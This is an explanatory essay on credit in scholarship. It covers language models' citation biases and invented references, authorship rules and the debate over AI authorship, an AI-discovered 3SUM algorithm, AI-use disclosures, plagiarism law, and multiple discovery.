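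In a follow-up with the same papers, *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could tell GPT-4o's lists from the human ones. The researchers represented each list as a network, with papers as points and citations between them as lines. Using only the shape of the network, a classifier was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same method separated either kind of list from randomly shuffled references about nine times in ten. Adding numerical summaries of the content of the titles and abstracts raised accuracy on the model's lists to as much as 93 per cent. The model's references are connected to one another much as human ones are, but they differ in content.

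In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models the papers they could cite, so the models did not have to rely on memory. They collected 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning, kept the titles and abstracts, replaced the authors' names with invented ones, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each time, a model saw 30 randomly chosen papers and wrote a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. If the models had chosen at random, the 12 most-cited papers would have received 15.6 per cent of the citations. With eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those 12 papers received between 23 and 30 per cent, and models from different companies largely favoured the same papers.

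Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks. Their favourites received 18.9 per cent, against 18.7 per cent for random choice on those tasks. One expert did 41 of the 53, so the human comparison is weak evidence, and choices that look random are not necessarily good ones. Still, the models favoured the same papers with every sign of status hidden, so something in the titles and abstracts must have influenced their choices. When there was no limit on the number of references, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no favourites. The effect therefore depends on limited space, which is usual in published papers.

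Using a model to choose references matters to both theories of citing. When a model picks a paper from its abstract, the citation doesn't acknowledge a debt in Kaplan's sense. It may still support a claim or place the citing paper in a debate fairly well, but if many authors accept such suggestions, citation counts will partly measure which abstracts models tend to select.

### References to papers that do not exist

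A model can also cite a paper that does not exist. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. Across all models, 55 per cent of the answers named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases. The rate was 35 per cent for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10 per cent, but it declined to answer about half the time.

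Many references to real papers also contained errors. Among those with a working identifier, 97 per cent gave the right journal and 96 per cent the right year, but only 52 per cent gave the right list of authors. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. A reader could find the paper from such a reference, but some of the people who wrote it would get no credit, like the doctors who ran the trials in Patel's review.

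Newer models do much better on some tasks. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55 per cent of the works cited by its GPT-3.5 version did not exist. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, which rarely invented a reference. This is compatible with the results of Topaz and colleagues, because a model writing a review can choose which works to cite, while Topaz and colleagues asked for the reference missing from a particular passage. In 50 of their 69 passages, that reference had been made up in a published paper. A model asked for such a reference may have no correct answer to give, and the best response is often to decline.

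In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large databases to estimate how many invented references get past the papers' authors. Some references have always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before language models were widely used. They estimated about 147,000 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. By that August, the rate was 0.39 per cent of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, a server used mainly by social scientists.

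Invented references spread credit unevenly. The real researchers they named had published 69 per cent more papers on average than those named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent authors. Review catches few invented references. Of those that Zhao and colleagues found in preprints later published in journals, 85 per cent remained in the published version.

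These figures bear on the old question of whether authors read what they cite. A citation to a non-existent paper is stronger evidence that they don't than a copied misprint is, since an author who copied a misprint may still have read the paper. However, the author may have read a real paper whose reference a model then mangled. One researcher gave a model a complete and correct set of references to reformat just before a deadline, and it added a non-existent paper that listed the researcher as an author alongside some famous names.

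That story comes from a dispute about NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, and its staff checked whatever the software flagged. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reported the result. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) puts the number of papers with fake citations at 53, about 1 per cent of those scanned. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 53. GPTZero was promoting a tool for checking references at the time, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. That is a reason to look closely at borderline cases, though anyone can check whether a cited paper exists by searching for its title.

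The NeurIPS board said that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted entry. Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, replied in *Machine learning research is not serious research* that authors cite earlier work partly as evidence for their claims, so a conference should treat an invented reference as it would an invented experimental result. The board is right that a proof can be sound when one of its references is fictional. But its argument doesn't cover claims supported only by a reference, because if that reference is invented, the reader has no evidence for the claim.

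A commenter on the post suggested that many authors regard references as a formality, and that how serious it is to invent one should depend on whether the statement needed a reference at all. If something like two-fifths of references are perfunctory, that standard would excuse many invented ones. But it covers only the support for the claim. An invented reference also wastes the time of everyone who looks for it, and if a real paper belonged in its place, the people who wrote that paper lose the credit.

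## Authorship and acknowledgements

References credit people for work they have already published. People who help produce a new paper get credit either as authors under its title or in a line of thanks near the end. Authorship is worth far more because authors can list the paper on a CV and collect its citations. In return, their colleagues expect them to answer for what is in it.

Medical journals set out this bargain most fully. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to meet four conditions. An author must have contributed substantially to the work's design or data, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it, which includes helping to resolve any question about its accuracy or integrity. People who only raised money,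 provided general supervision or edited the prose are acknowledged but not listed as authors. Anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the others, so senior researchers may not exclude a junior colleague by never showing them the draft.

According to *Authorship*, an article by a network of journal editors, ICMJE added its newest condition, accountability, in August 2013 because some authors could not or would not answer inquiries about possible misconduct in their own papers. Universities have been slower to link credit with accountability. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* describes a 2024 search of the websites of 146 leading American research universities. All but one had authorship guidelines, but only 61 of those 145 made the link explicitly.

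Because a list of names doesn't show who did what, many journals ask authors to describe their contributions using the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, which became an American national standard in 2022. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines 14 roles: conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing the original draft, reviewing and editing it, visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. These roles do not determine who counts as an author, since someone who only raised the money has a CRediT role but does not meet ICMJE's criteria for authorship.

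### The order and number of names

In much of biology and medicine, the first author did most of the work and the last one heads the laboratory. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically. The American Mathematical Society explained in a 2004 statement that ideas in joint work grow out of discussion, so asking who had which idea is often meaningless. Alphabetical order avoids quarrels, but it isn't quite neutral. Liran Einav and Leeat Yariv found in 2006 that economists with surnames early in the alphabet were more likely to have tenure at leading American departments. They found no such pattern in psychology, where authors don't use alphabetical order.

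Particle physicists also list authors alphabetically, but their lists are much longer. In 2015 the two teams that had discovered the Higgs boson at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of its mass with 5,154 authors. The names and institutions filled 24 of the paper's 33 pages. Most of these people built, ran and calibrated the detectors, or wrote the software. They wrote none of the text, but the measurement would have been impossible without them.

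Collaborations of this size need rules for deciding who is listed as an author. The mathematician Michael Harris describes some of them in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, drawing on an essay by the historian Peter Galison. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford made every physicist in the collaboration an author of its physics papers, and added the engineers for the first paper only. A team at Fermilab, near Chicago, decided in 1994 that an author must spend twelve hours a week on a range of tasks for the experiment. Such rules base authorship more on membership in the collaboration than on writing the paper.

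### Invisible technicians

In *The Invisible Technician* (1989), the historian Steven Shapin wrote about people who got neither authorship nor thanks. His main example was Robert Boyle, who paid a series of assistants to build his apparatus, run it and record the results. Boyle named few of them, and tended to mention an assistant when something had gone wrong. He was more generous to Denis Papin, admitting that Papin had performed most of the experiments in one late book, written them up and drawn some of the conclusions, but the book still appeared under Boyle's name.

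Shapin argued that readers trusted a gentleman's word but not a paid servant's. Boyle could vouch for an experiment that somebody else had performed, and the person who vouched for it got the credit. This early form of the link between credit and responsibility worked against skilled people who lacked social standing.

By the twentieth century such helpers often got a line of thanks. In 1975 the statistician G. A. Watterson published a way of estimating genetic diversity that population geneticists still use. He thanked "Mrs. M. Wu" for help with the numerical work, especially for computing one of the tables. In a 2019 study, Samantha Dung and colleagues looked for such people in the journal *Theoretical Population Biology*. They found that in the 1970s women were 59 per cent of the programmers whom authors thanked, but only 7 per cent of the authors.

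The acknowledgement in Watterson's paper made it possible to find Margaret Wu more than forty years later, and most of Boyle's assistants got less credit than that. But citation indexes credit a paper to its authors, so she gained nothing from the paper's thousands of citations. People who are thanked also have no duty to answer for the work. ICMJE does advise journals to get written permission from everyone who is thanked, because readers may assume that those people endorse the conclusions.

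### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Several papers listed ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in November 2022. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, responded in February 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. It also cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The American Mathematical Society has adopted this position (*Use of Artificial Intelligence*), and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has the same rule. Authors may use AI tools but must disclose this, and they are responsible for the result.

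In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) doubts that lack of accountability is a good reason to deny AI systems authorship. He agrees that they cannot answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors can't either. A specialist who analysed one set of data in a large medical trial may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody understands both the whole argument and every part of it. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement, which might already qualify some AI systems as authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would disqualify a great many human authors. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would keep most current authors and still exclude machines.

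Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the existing rule by distinguishing causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but we blame the parent who wasn't watching. They think current AI systems are in the child's position because they lack moral understanding and motivation. If data turn out to be false, a person must answer for them, not the software. This is a good argument that every paper needs at least one person who will answer for it, but it doesn't show that everyone who gets credit must be such a person, which is the claim Levy disputes.

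Some mathematicians would go further than Levy. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026), Timothy Gowers explained why he had not signed the declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. He imagines an AI system that reads the literature, picks its own problems and produces computer-checked proofs, leaving nothing for a human to take credit or responsibility for. Harris replies that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and spelled out a proof, nobody would call the pile its author. He also thinks argument alone cannot settle the matter, because authorship is a social status and communities decide who may hold it.

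### The 3SUM paper

A case close to Gowers's arose in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −5, 2 and 3 do. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² for a list of *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The paper's method lowers it to 1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the paper lowers its exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

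The savings are tiny. For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent smaller than *n*², and the new algorithm has enormous overheads that the formula leaves out. But researchers had used the two hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard, and that evidence is now gone.

Neither author discovered the algorithm, and they say so on the first page. According to their last section, an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in cryptography and asked it to check and improve certain constructions. The model instead found the algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or parts of words) with no human input. In September Anthropic showed the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.

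The paper's central algorithm is essentially the model's. The two authors rewrote it for readers outside the specialty and replaced one of its steps with results already in the literature. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers queries one at a time and used it to refute three further conjectures. Claude helped with the writing and figures and with checking details. Once the paper was complete, an internal model verified the main results in Lean, a proof-checking language. The authors take full responsibility for the contents.

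Vassilevska Williams gave a blunter account a week later. She said the model's proof reinvented things it could have cited, left out many citations, used unnecessary algebra and gave only a randomised algorithm, and that she and Alman had worked to repair all of this. She also thought the field had been very close. In 2022 and 2023 she and her doctoral student Shyan Akmal had tried the same approach with different algebraic identities, without success, and Akmal's notes had not been published.

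She then ran an experiment with two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. She gave them Akmal's notes, the 1982 Don Coppersmith paper that the new algorithm builds on, and the paper that posed the three conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures on the first attempt, in less than half an hour, and produced the key algorithm after a second prompt. When she left out the notes, each model failed all three times. She did few runs and already knew that Coppersmith's paper was the right one to attach, but she attached it every time, so the notes probably made the difference. She doesn't suggest that Anthropic's internal model had seen them. Still, neither Akmal nor the Anthropic employee appears in the published acknowledgements.

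Under ICMJE's conditions, the model does not qualify as an author of this paper. It clearly made a substantial contribution, but it could not approve the final version or be accountable for it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams meet all four conditions, since they extended the result as well as writing it up. The rule has therefore served its purpose, because two experts can answer for the proof.

It does less well at showing who deserves credit for the discovery. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), a follow-up, cites the paper in the usual form, which gives the two human names but not Claude's. The cited paper mentions Claude on its first page, but someone who only counts citations won't see that. Vassilevska Williams thinks that credit for the ideas now belongs to the whole field, whose work the machines draw on, and that authors can claim credit only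 for explaining them.

Resnik and his colleagues anticipated papers to which no human had contributed enough to qualify as an author. They would require people to take a substantial part in the research from the start or, failing that, to add work of their own, such as auditing the analysis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did something like the latter. Adding work in this way ensures that a paper has a qualified author, but it doesn't make that author the discoverer.

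AI companies have tried other arrangements. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refutes another well-known hypothesis, came out three weeks later and lists the company as its author. A label on its page describes the text as mainly AI-generated, with some parts understood by humans. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but attributed the arguments to its system, saying that human authorship would misrepresent how they arose. That separates credit from responsibility, much as Levy thought possible. The ACM, the main association of computer scientists, would accept neither arrangement in its journals, because it requires every author to be an identifiable human being and does not allow collective authorship, as Harris notes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*.

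### Statements of AI use

If a byline can't show what a machine contributed, readers have to rely on the authors to tell them. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician Hendrik De Bie (2026) counted how many do. He opened all 152 new papers, by about 300 authors, in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories from 14 to 18 September 2026.

| What the authors disclosed | Papers | Share |
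|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| They had used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI for language, typesetting or figures only | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

In analysis, 28 of 76 papers reported using AI for the mathematics, as did 25 of 76 in representation theory. De Bie thinks the true figure is probably higher than a third. His count can't show how much higher, because authors who didn't mention AI may have used none or chosen not to report it. If all of them had used it for the mathematics, the share would be 91 per cent.

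De Bie also wrote to each paper's authors and had received 33 replies when he published. Several authors promised to add a statement, while some refused to name the model they had used. He recommends saying which model did what, down to the particular theorem, and disclosing any money or early access from an AI company. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's account would meet most of that standard, though it does not identify the internal model. Springer, a large publisher, has told a journal board on which De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

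A vague disclosure requirement may not achieve much. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that had one. At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were poor and relied heavily on AI, and authors who broke the rule rarely faced any penalty. One group admitted that they had never read their own submission and had wanted to see whether a generated paper could get past the referees. The paper had human authors, as the rules demand, but none of them had taken responsibility for it.

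People could also buy authorship of a good paper. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, warns that a company could use AI to produce correct, publishable proofs and sell the authorship to mathematicians, and that journals have no way to detect this. A buyer who studied the proof could approve the paper and answer every question about it without having contributed to the discovery.

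## Plagiarism and the cases where no citation is owed

Plagiarism means presenting another person's words, ideas or results as one's own by leaving out due credit. Someone who buys a ready-made proof and presents it as their own is still plagiarizing, even with the seller's consent, because readers will credit the buyer with someone else's work.

The US government defined plagiarism in 2000 as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words "without giving appropriate credit", and research agencies have used the same sentence since. The latest version is the Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which covers biomedical and behavioural research that the Public Health Service supports, including everything the National Institutes of Health fund. Universities must follow it for accusations they receive on or after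 1 January 2026.

The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *ORI Issues Final Changes to Research Misconduct Regulations* (2024) that the revision keeps the old sentence and adds details that had long appeared only in guidance from the department's Office of Research Integrity. Copying sentences and paragraphs almost word for word counts as plagiarism if it "materially misleads the reader" about what the author contributed. Reusing a few stock phrases to describe a common method does not count, nor does reusing one's own earlier text. The rule also excludes disputes about authorship and credit, including those between former collaborators. A postdoc whose former supervisor publishes their joint work without naming the postdoc will have to complain under some other rule, even if the complaint is justified.

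The definition doesn't specify when credit is "appropriate". To find misconduct, an institution must show a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, which under the rule include professional norms. Investigators therefore have to ask what credit researchers in the field expect from each other.

### Intent and honest error

Leaving out credit is not by itself research misconduct. The institution must also show, on the balance of the evidence, that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk. Honest error is not misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity proposed a definition of honest error but dropped it because most commenters thought it unnecessary.

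In Naked Capitalism's *On Plagiarism and Related Issues* (2024), the economist Rajiv Sethi mentions the historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, who said she had "confused verbatim notes with her own words" in one of her books. A copyright claim followed and was settled. The federal rule did not cover her book, but if it had, the question would have been whether she knew her way of taking notes carried this risk and didn't care.

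University rules may be stricter than the federal standard. Sethi describes a document in which successive edits blended borrowed wording into the rest. Nobody meant to deceive, but Harvard's guidelines for students would still class the result as "mosaic plagiarism". In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, some experts accuse OpenAI of misconduct for leaving out the sources of its results. Anyone making that accusation would have to prove more under the federal standard than under Harvard's.

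### Copyright, missed references and scooping

Martin (2026) points out in *Automated plagiarism* that people often confuse plagiarism with copyright infringement. Copyright covers wording, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Circular 31* lists scientific discoveries, mathematical principles, formulas and algorithms among the things copyright does not cover. Someone who plagiarises a colleague's theorem in new words therefore does not infringe copyright. Publishing a chapter of Darwin under one's own name is also plagiarism but not infringement, because the copyright has expired.

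Naming the source does not excuse infringement either. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Under *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022), courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on its market, but the listed factors do not include credit. Copyright law is also harder on people who copy by accident. In 1976 an American judge held that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed an earlier hit, "He's So Fine", although the judge thought Harrison had copied it subconsciously.

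The legal scholars Lemley and Ouellette (2025), in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, argue that the law should leave plagiarism to norms and academic penalties. In *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), a reply to them, Brian Frye rejects the norms as well and would let authors decide when to give credit. He has a point that the norm isn't universal. Lawyers freely copy each other's contracts, and nobody minds, because clients don't hire lawyers to write original clauses. But scientists are rewarded largely through recognition, and Frye's proposal would leave the decision to give credit to the person who benefits from withholding it.

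An author who has never seen an earlier paper has taken nothing from it, so leaving it out is a missed reference, not plagiarism. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) argue in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that citation should depend on whether the author used a publication, not on whether it was the first or most important on its topic. That standard makes sense for their purpose, which is to have citation counts measure influence, but it is too lenient for an author who claims to have the first proof of something. If a proof appeared in 1994, that claim misleads readers even though the author took nothing. Authors who claim novelty therefore ought to search the literature and publish a correction if they later find that they missed something.

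*Scooping* means publishing a result before a rival who is working on the same thing. The rival may lose the credit for years of work, but a scientist who reached the result independently has done nothing wrong. The same is not true of a scientist who got the idea while refereeing the rival's manuscript or grant application, and the federal definition of misconduct expressly covers plagiarism in reviewing research.

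### What everyone knows

Merton called the use of other people's work "legitimate appropriation" when the user credits the source. But some ideas can be used without credit. Newton called them "old notions" in his reply to Hooke, and writers now call them *common knowledge*.

*What's Love Got to Do with It* (Rose, 1996), an essay on how students learn to cite, refers to a writing handbook that requires no reference for what the experts in a field know collectively, but does require one for what an individual expert asserts, such as a hypothesis or the result of a study. Whether a reference is needed also depends on the readers. A geneticist writing for geneticists can say without a reference that most human DNA does not code for proteins, but might add one for lawyers. The reference would be there to let the lawyers check the claim, since no geneticist would feel robbed of credit without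 it.

Citing too much can also hurt a writer. Rose points out that a student who explains that Shakespeare was an Elizabethan dramatist, or who gives a source for something everyone in the field knows, looks like an outsider. To a specialist, an unnecessary reference suggests that the writer found the fact surprising.

General education is exempt for further reasons. Nobody cites the teacher who taught them algebra, although a physicist may use algebra in every line of a paper and owe that teacher more than any author in the reference list. The teacher did not invent algebra, so a citation would credit the wrong person. The debt also isn't tied to any particular statement. Bornmann and Leibel accept that it may be neither possible nor desirable to cite the source of every piece of knowledge that goes into a paper. Kochen's ideal paper, which cites every publication to which it owes something,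 would have to include school textbooks. But if a teacher showed the class a new, unpublished trick, a former pupil who builds a paper on it should name the teacher.

### Obliteration by incorporation

Much common knowledge was once somebody's discovery. Merton used the term *obliteration by incorporation* for an idea becoming so familiar that people stop citing its source. He thought that many of these apparent failures to give credit do give it, because the missing reference is "evident to knowing peers". For example, economists don't need a citation to know that the Nash equilibrium is named after John Nash.

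The information scientist Katherine McCain has measured how often publications mention the Nash equilibrium without citing Nash. (A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no player of a game can do better by changing strategy alone.) For *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation* (2011), she collected almost 5,300 database records of publications from 1950 to 2008 that cited Nash's papers or used the phrase "Nash equilibrium". In each year of the last decade of that period, between 60 and 70 per cent of the references to the idea used the phrase without citing Nash.

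Database records contain little more than a paper's title, abstract, keywords and reference list, so they show whether a paper cites Nash but not what it cites where the phrase occurs. In *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain therefore read citations in context for John Maynard Smith's "evolutionarily stable strategy", a behaviour that no rival behaviour can displace once it is common in a population. In *Mining full‐text journal articles to assess obliteration by incorporation* (2015), she searched complete articles for two of the economist Herbert Simon's terms. "Bounded rationality" is the idea that people decide with limited information and limited reasoning ability, and "satisficing" means settling for an option that is good enough.

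| Term | Material searched | Did not cite the originator | Cited nobody for the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Database records, last decade to 2008 | 60–70% a year | – |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy | Database records, 2002 and 2008 | 62% and 53% | Lower, with no clear trend |
| Bounded rationality | Full text, economics, 1987–2011 | 82% | 43% |
| Satisficing | Full text, economics, 1987–2011 | 64% | About 30% |

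As the gap between the last two columns shows, about two-fifths of the economics articles that mentioned bounded rationality cited someone else for it instead of Simon. An earlier study of the same phrase, *Assessing obliteration by incorporation in a full-text database*, found that many such substitutes cited Simon themselves. A reader could therefore trace the idea back to him in two steps, although a citation index would not count the article as citing him.

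Physics shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) used software to find phrases that point unmistakably to founding papers, and counted the articles that used such a phrase without citing the paper. Across 343 topics, founding papers had on average 0.98 of these "hidden citations" for each ordinary one. The 1981 paper that proposed cosmic inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The method works on topics, so figures for single papers are rough. The chance that an article mentioning an idea also cites its founding paper fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years. It also fell as people mentioned the idea more often, but the number of citations the topic already had made almost no difference.

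These counts show what authors do, which is not enough to establish a norm. But if well over half of the authors who write "Nash equilibrium" leave out the reference and no referee objects, then by Hart's test no norm requires it. Merton regarded this kind of neglect as a high honour. It honours Nash more than Simon, because "Nash equilibrium" still names its discoverer, while a student can use "bounded rationality" for years without hearing of Simon.

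### Four hard cases

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with little formal training in mathematics when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. Much of what he had found was already known in Europe, and Hardy later estimated that about two-thirds of his best Indian work was rediscovery. Ramanujan had not plagiarised the earlier mathematicians, because he had taken nothing from them, and he could hardly have searched journals he had no access to. Even a reasonable search can miss earlier work. Hardy did not recognise one pair of formulas Ramanujan sent, now called the Rogers–Ramanujan identities, and neither did the specialists he asked, although L. J. Rogers had published proofs in 1894. Ramanujan came across Rogers's paper by chance in about 1917. From then on he owed Rogers a reference, because writing about the formulas without one would have misled readers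 about who came first.

Unconscious recall looks like independent rediscovery from the outside. A scientist reads an idea, forgets the paper, and years later has the idea again and thinks it is new. Unlike Ramanujan, this scientist got the idea from somebody, so credit is owed, but nobody can be blamed for failing to credit a source they don't remember. The federal rule would normally treat this as honest error. The scientist becomes blameworthy if they are shown the source and refuse to correct the record. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe a newer variant, which they call the "provenance problem". A researcher drafts a paper with ChatGPT, and the text repeats an insight from an obscure 1975 paper. The researcher has never read that paper, so trying to remember the source would not help.

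Someone who writes a review article can cite a particular paper for each finding. But their general sense of where the field is going came from all the hundreds of papers they read, so no reference for it would be accurate. It is harder to decide what readers of the review should cite. Suppose a chemist learns of a discovery from a review and never opens the original. By Bornmann and Leibel's standard, the chemist should cite the review, since that is what the chemist used, but then the credit goes to the person who summarised the discovery. Meng and colleagues found that this happens often, sometimes because journals limit the number of references. The honest solution is to read the original and cite it, along with the review if it helped.

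An idea heard in a seminar belongs to the speaker, because the definition of plagiarism covers another person's ideas whether or not they are in print. A listener who uses it can cite a personal communication or thank the speaker in the acknowledgements. Plagiarism is harder to prove in this case than with a published paper. The revised federal rule counts records of oral presentations as part of the research record, but slides rarely contain remarks made during questions. The listener owes more for a contribution, such as a worked-out strategy for a proof, than for advice, such as "Someone should try this on mice." Most seminar remarks lie somewhere between.

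### A test for when a debt exists

An author who is unsure whether to cite can ask how specific the borrowed idea is, whether the field still credits it to someone, and whether reasonable effort would have found the source.

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a drug changes the weight of mice. Comparing the average weights of two groups is too general to need a source. To judge whether the difference could be chance, the biologist uses Student's *t*-test. William Gosset published this specific method in 1908 under the name "Student", but biologists treat it as common property and nobody expects a reference. The biologist also applies a statistician's 2024 correction for mice that come from the same litter. This correction is specific, people still regard it as the statistician's, and a quick search would find it, so the biologist should cite it.

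Whether an author owes a reference depends on how specific the idea is and whose it is. The author's effort affects only how much blame they deserve for omitting the reference, so Ramanujan needed to credit Rogers once he knew about him.

What counts as reasonable effort is changing. *The machine use of human beings* (2026) argues that researchers can no longer find most of the work relevant to theirs, and that search engines, recommendation systems and language models all favour the most repeated statement of a result over the first. A diligent author may therefore find a source and still credit the wrong person. But an author can now also ask a language model whether anyone has already proved a result, and it may find in minutes a paper that Hardy's colleagues missed for years. As such searches become easier, not knowing about earlier work becomes a weaker excuse for failing to cite it.

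The test is inconclusive while an idea is still becoming common knowledge. McCain found that the share of articles that did not cite Simon varied between economics, management and psychology, so the same sentence may need a reference in one journal and not in another. It is safer to cite in such cases, because an extra reference takes up only a line and a missing one may deprive somebody of credit. An author can also pass the test while repeating a field's mistake, as when everyone credits an idea to the famous person who popularised it, but anyone who knows where the idea came from ought to say so.

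A harder problem is that an author can owe a great deal to many papers but very little to each one. Hundreds of papers may shape a reviewer's judgement without any of them contributing enough to deserve a reference, so applying the test to one paper at a time shows no debt. The same difficulty arises when people compare training a language model with a person's learning. Some textbook authors deal with the problem by adding a note on the books they learned from, which credits the main influences without tying them to particular sentences.

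## Rivals and partners on the same problem

The calculus and the Rogers–Ramanujan identities are two of many multiple discoveries. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, put the number on record in the thousands. He thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Macaulay and Engels, among others, had independently reached this explanation before him.

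In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton went on to argue that multiple discovery is the rule, and that discoveries usually have a single discoverer only because the first paper stopped everyone else working on the problem. As evidence, Merton pointed to scientists' concern for priority, which would make little sense if they thought nobody else was close. But some of them may be wrong to think they have close rivals.

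Merton also defended the apparent waste of having several groups work on the same problem. Nobody knows how many people must work on a hard problem to make a solution likely, so a funder who backs only one group may get no result. A second discovery can also spread an idea that was overlooked the first time. In 1831 Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, described something close to natural selection in an appendix to a book about timber for ships. Hardly any naturalists noticed, and biologists learned the idea from Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who published it 27 years later.

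Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail, and Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, reported that the share leading to a serious dispute over priority fell over time. It was 92 per cent for the 36 cases before 1700, 72 per cent in the eighteenth century, 59 per cent in the second half of the nineteenth and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton argued that scientists in crowded fields had learned to expect that others would make the same discovery, and so were slower to suspect theft. Dated journal articles probably helped too, by settling questions that Newton and Leibniz had to argue from private letters. The earliest figure may be too high, because quarrels left letters and pamphlets behind, while amicable agreements may have left no record.

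### Darwin and Wallace, 1858

Wallace was collecting animal specimens for a living in what is now Indonesia when he wrote an essay on natural selection in February 1858. He posted it to Darwin, with whom he had been corresponding, and asked him to pass it to the geologist Charles Lyell if he thought it novel and interesting enough. Darwin had been working on the same theory for about twenty years but had published none of it. He had written it out at length in 1844, shown that essay to the botanist Joseph Hooker, and summarised his views in 1857 for the American botanist Asa Gray.

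On 18 June Darwin sent Wallace's essay to Lyell. He wrote that Wallace "does not say he wishes me to publish" it, but that he would offer at once to send it to a journal, and all his own originality would "be smashed". A week later he asked Lyell whether he could honourably publish a sketch of his own (Darwin Correspondence Project, *To Charles Lyell*). He had not intended to publish one before the essay came, and he wondered whether receiving it had tied his hands. He wrote that he "would far rather burn my whole book" than let Wallace or anyone else think he had behaved in a paltry way. His baby son was seriously ill and died three days later, and Darwin left the decision to Lyell and Hooker.

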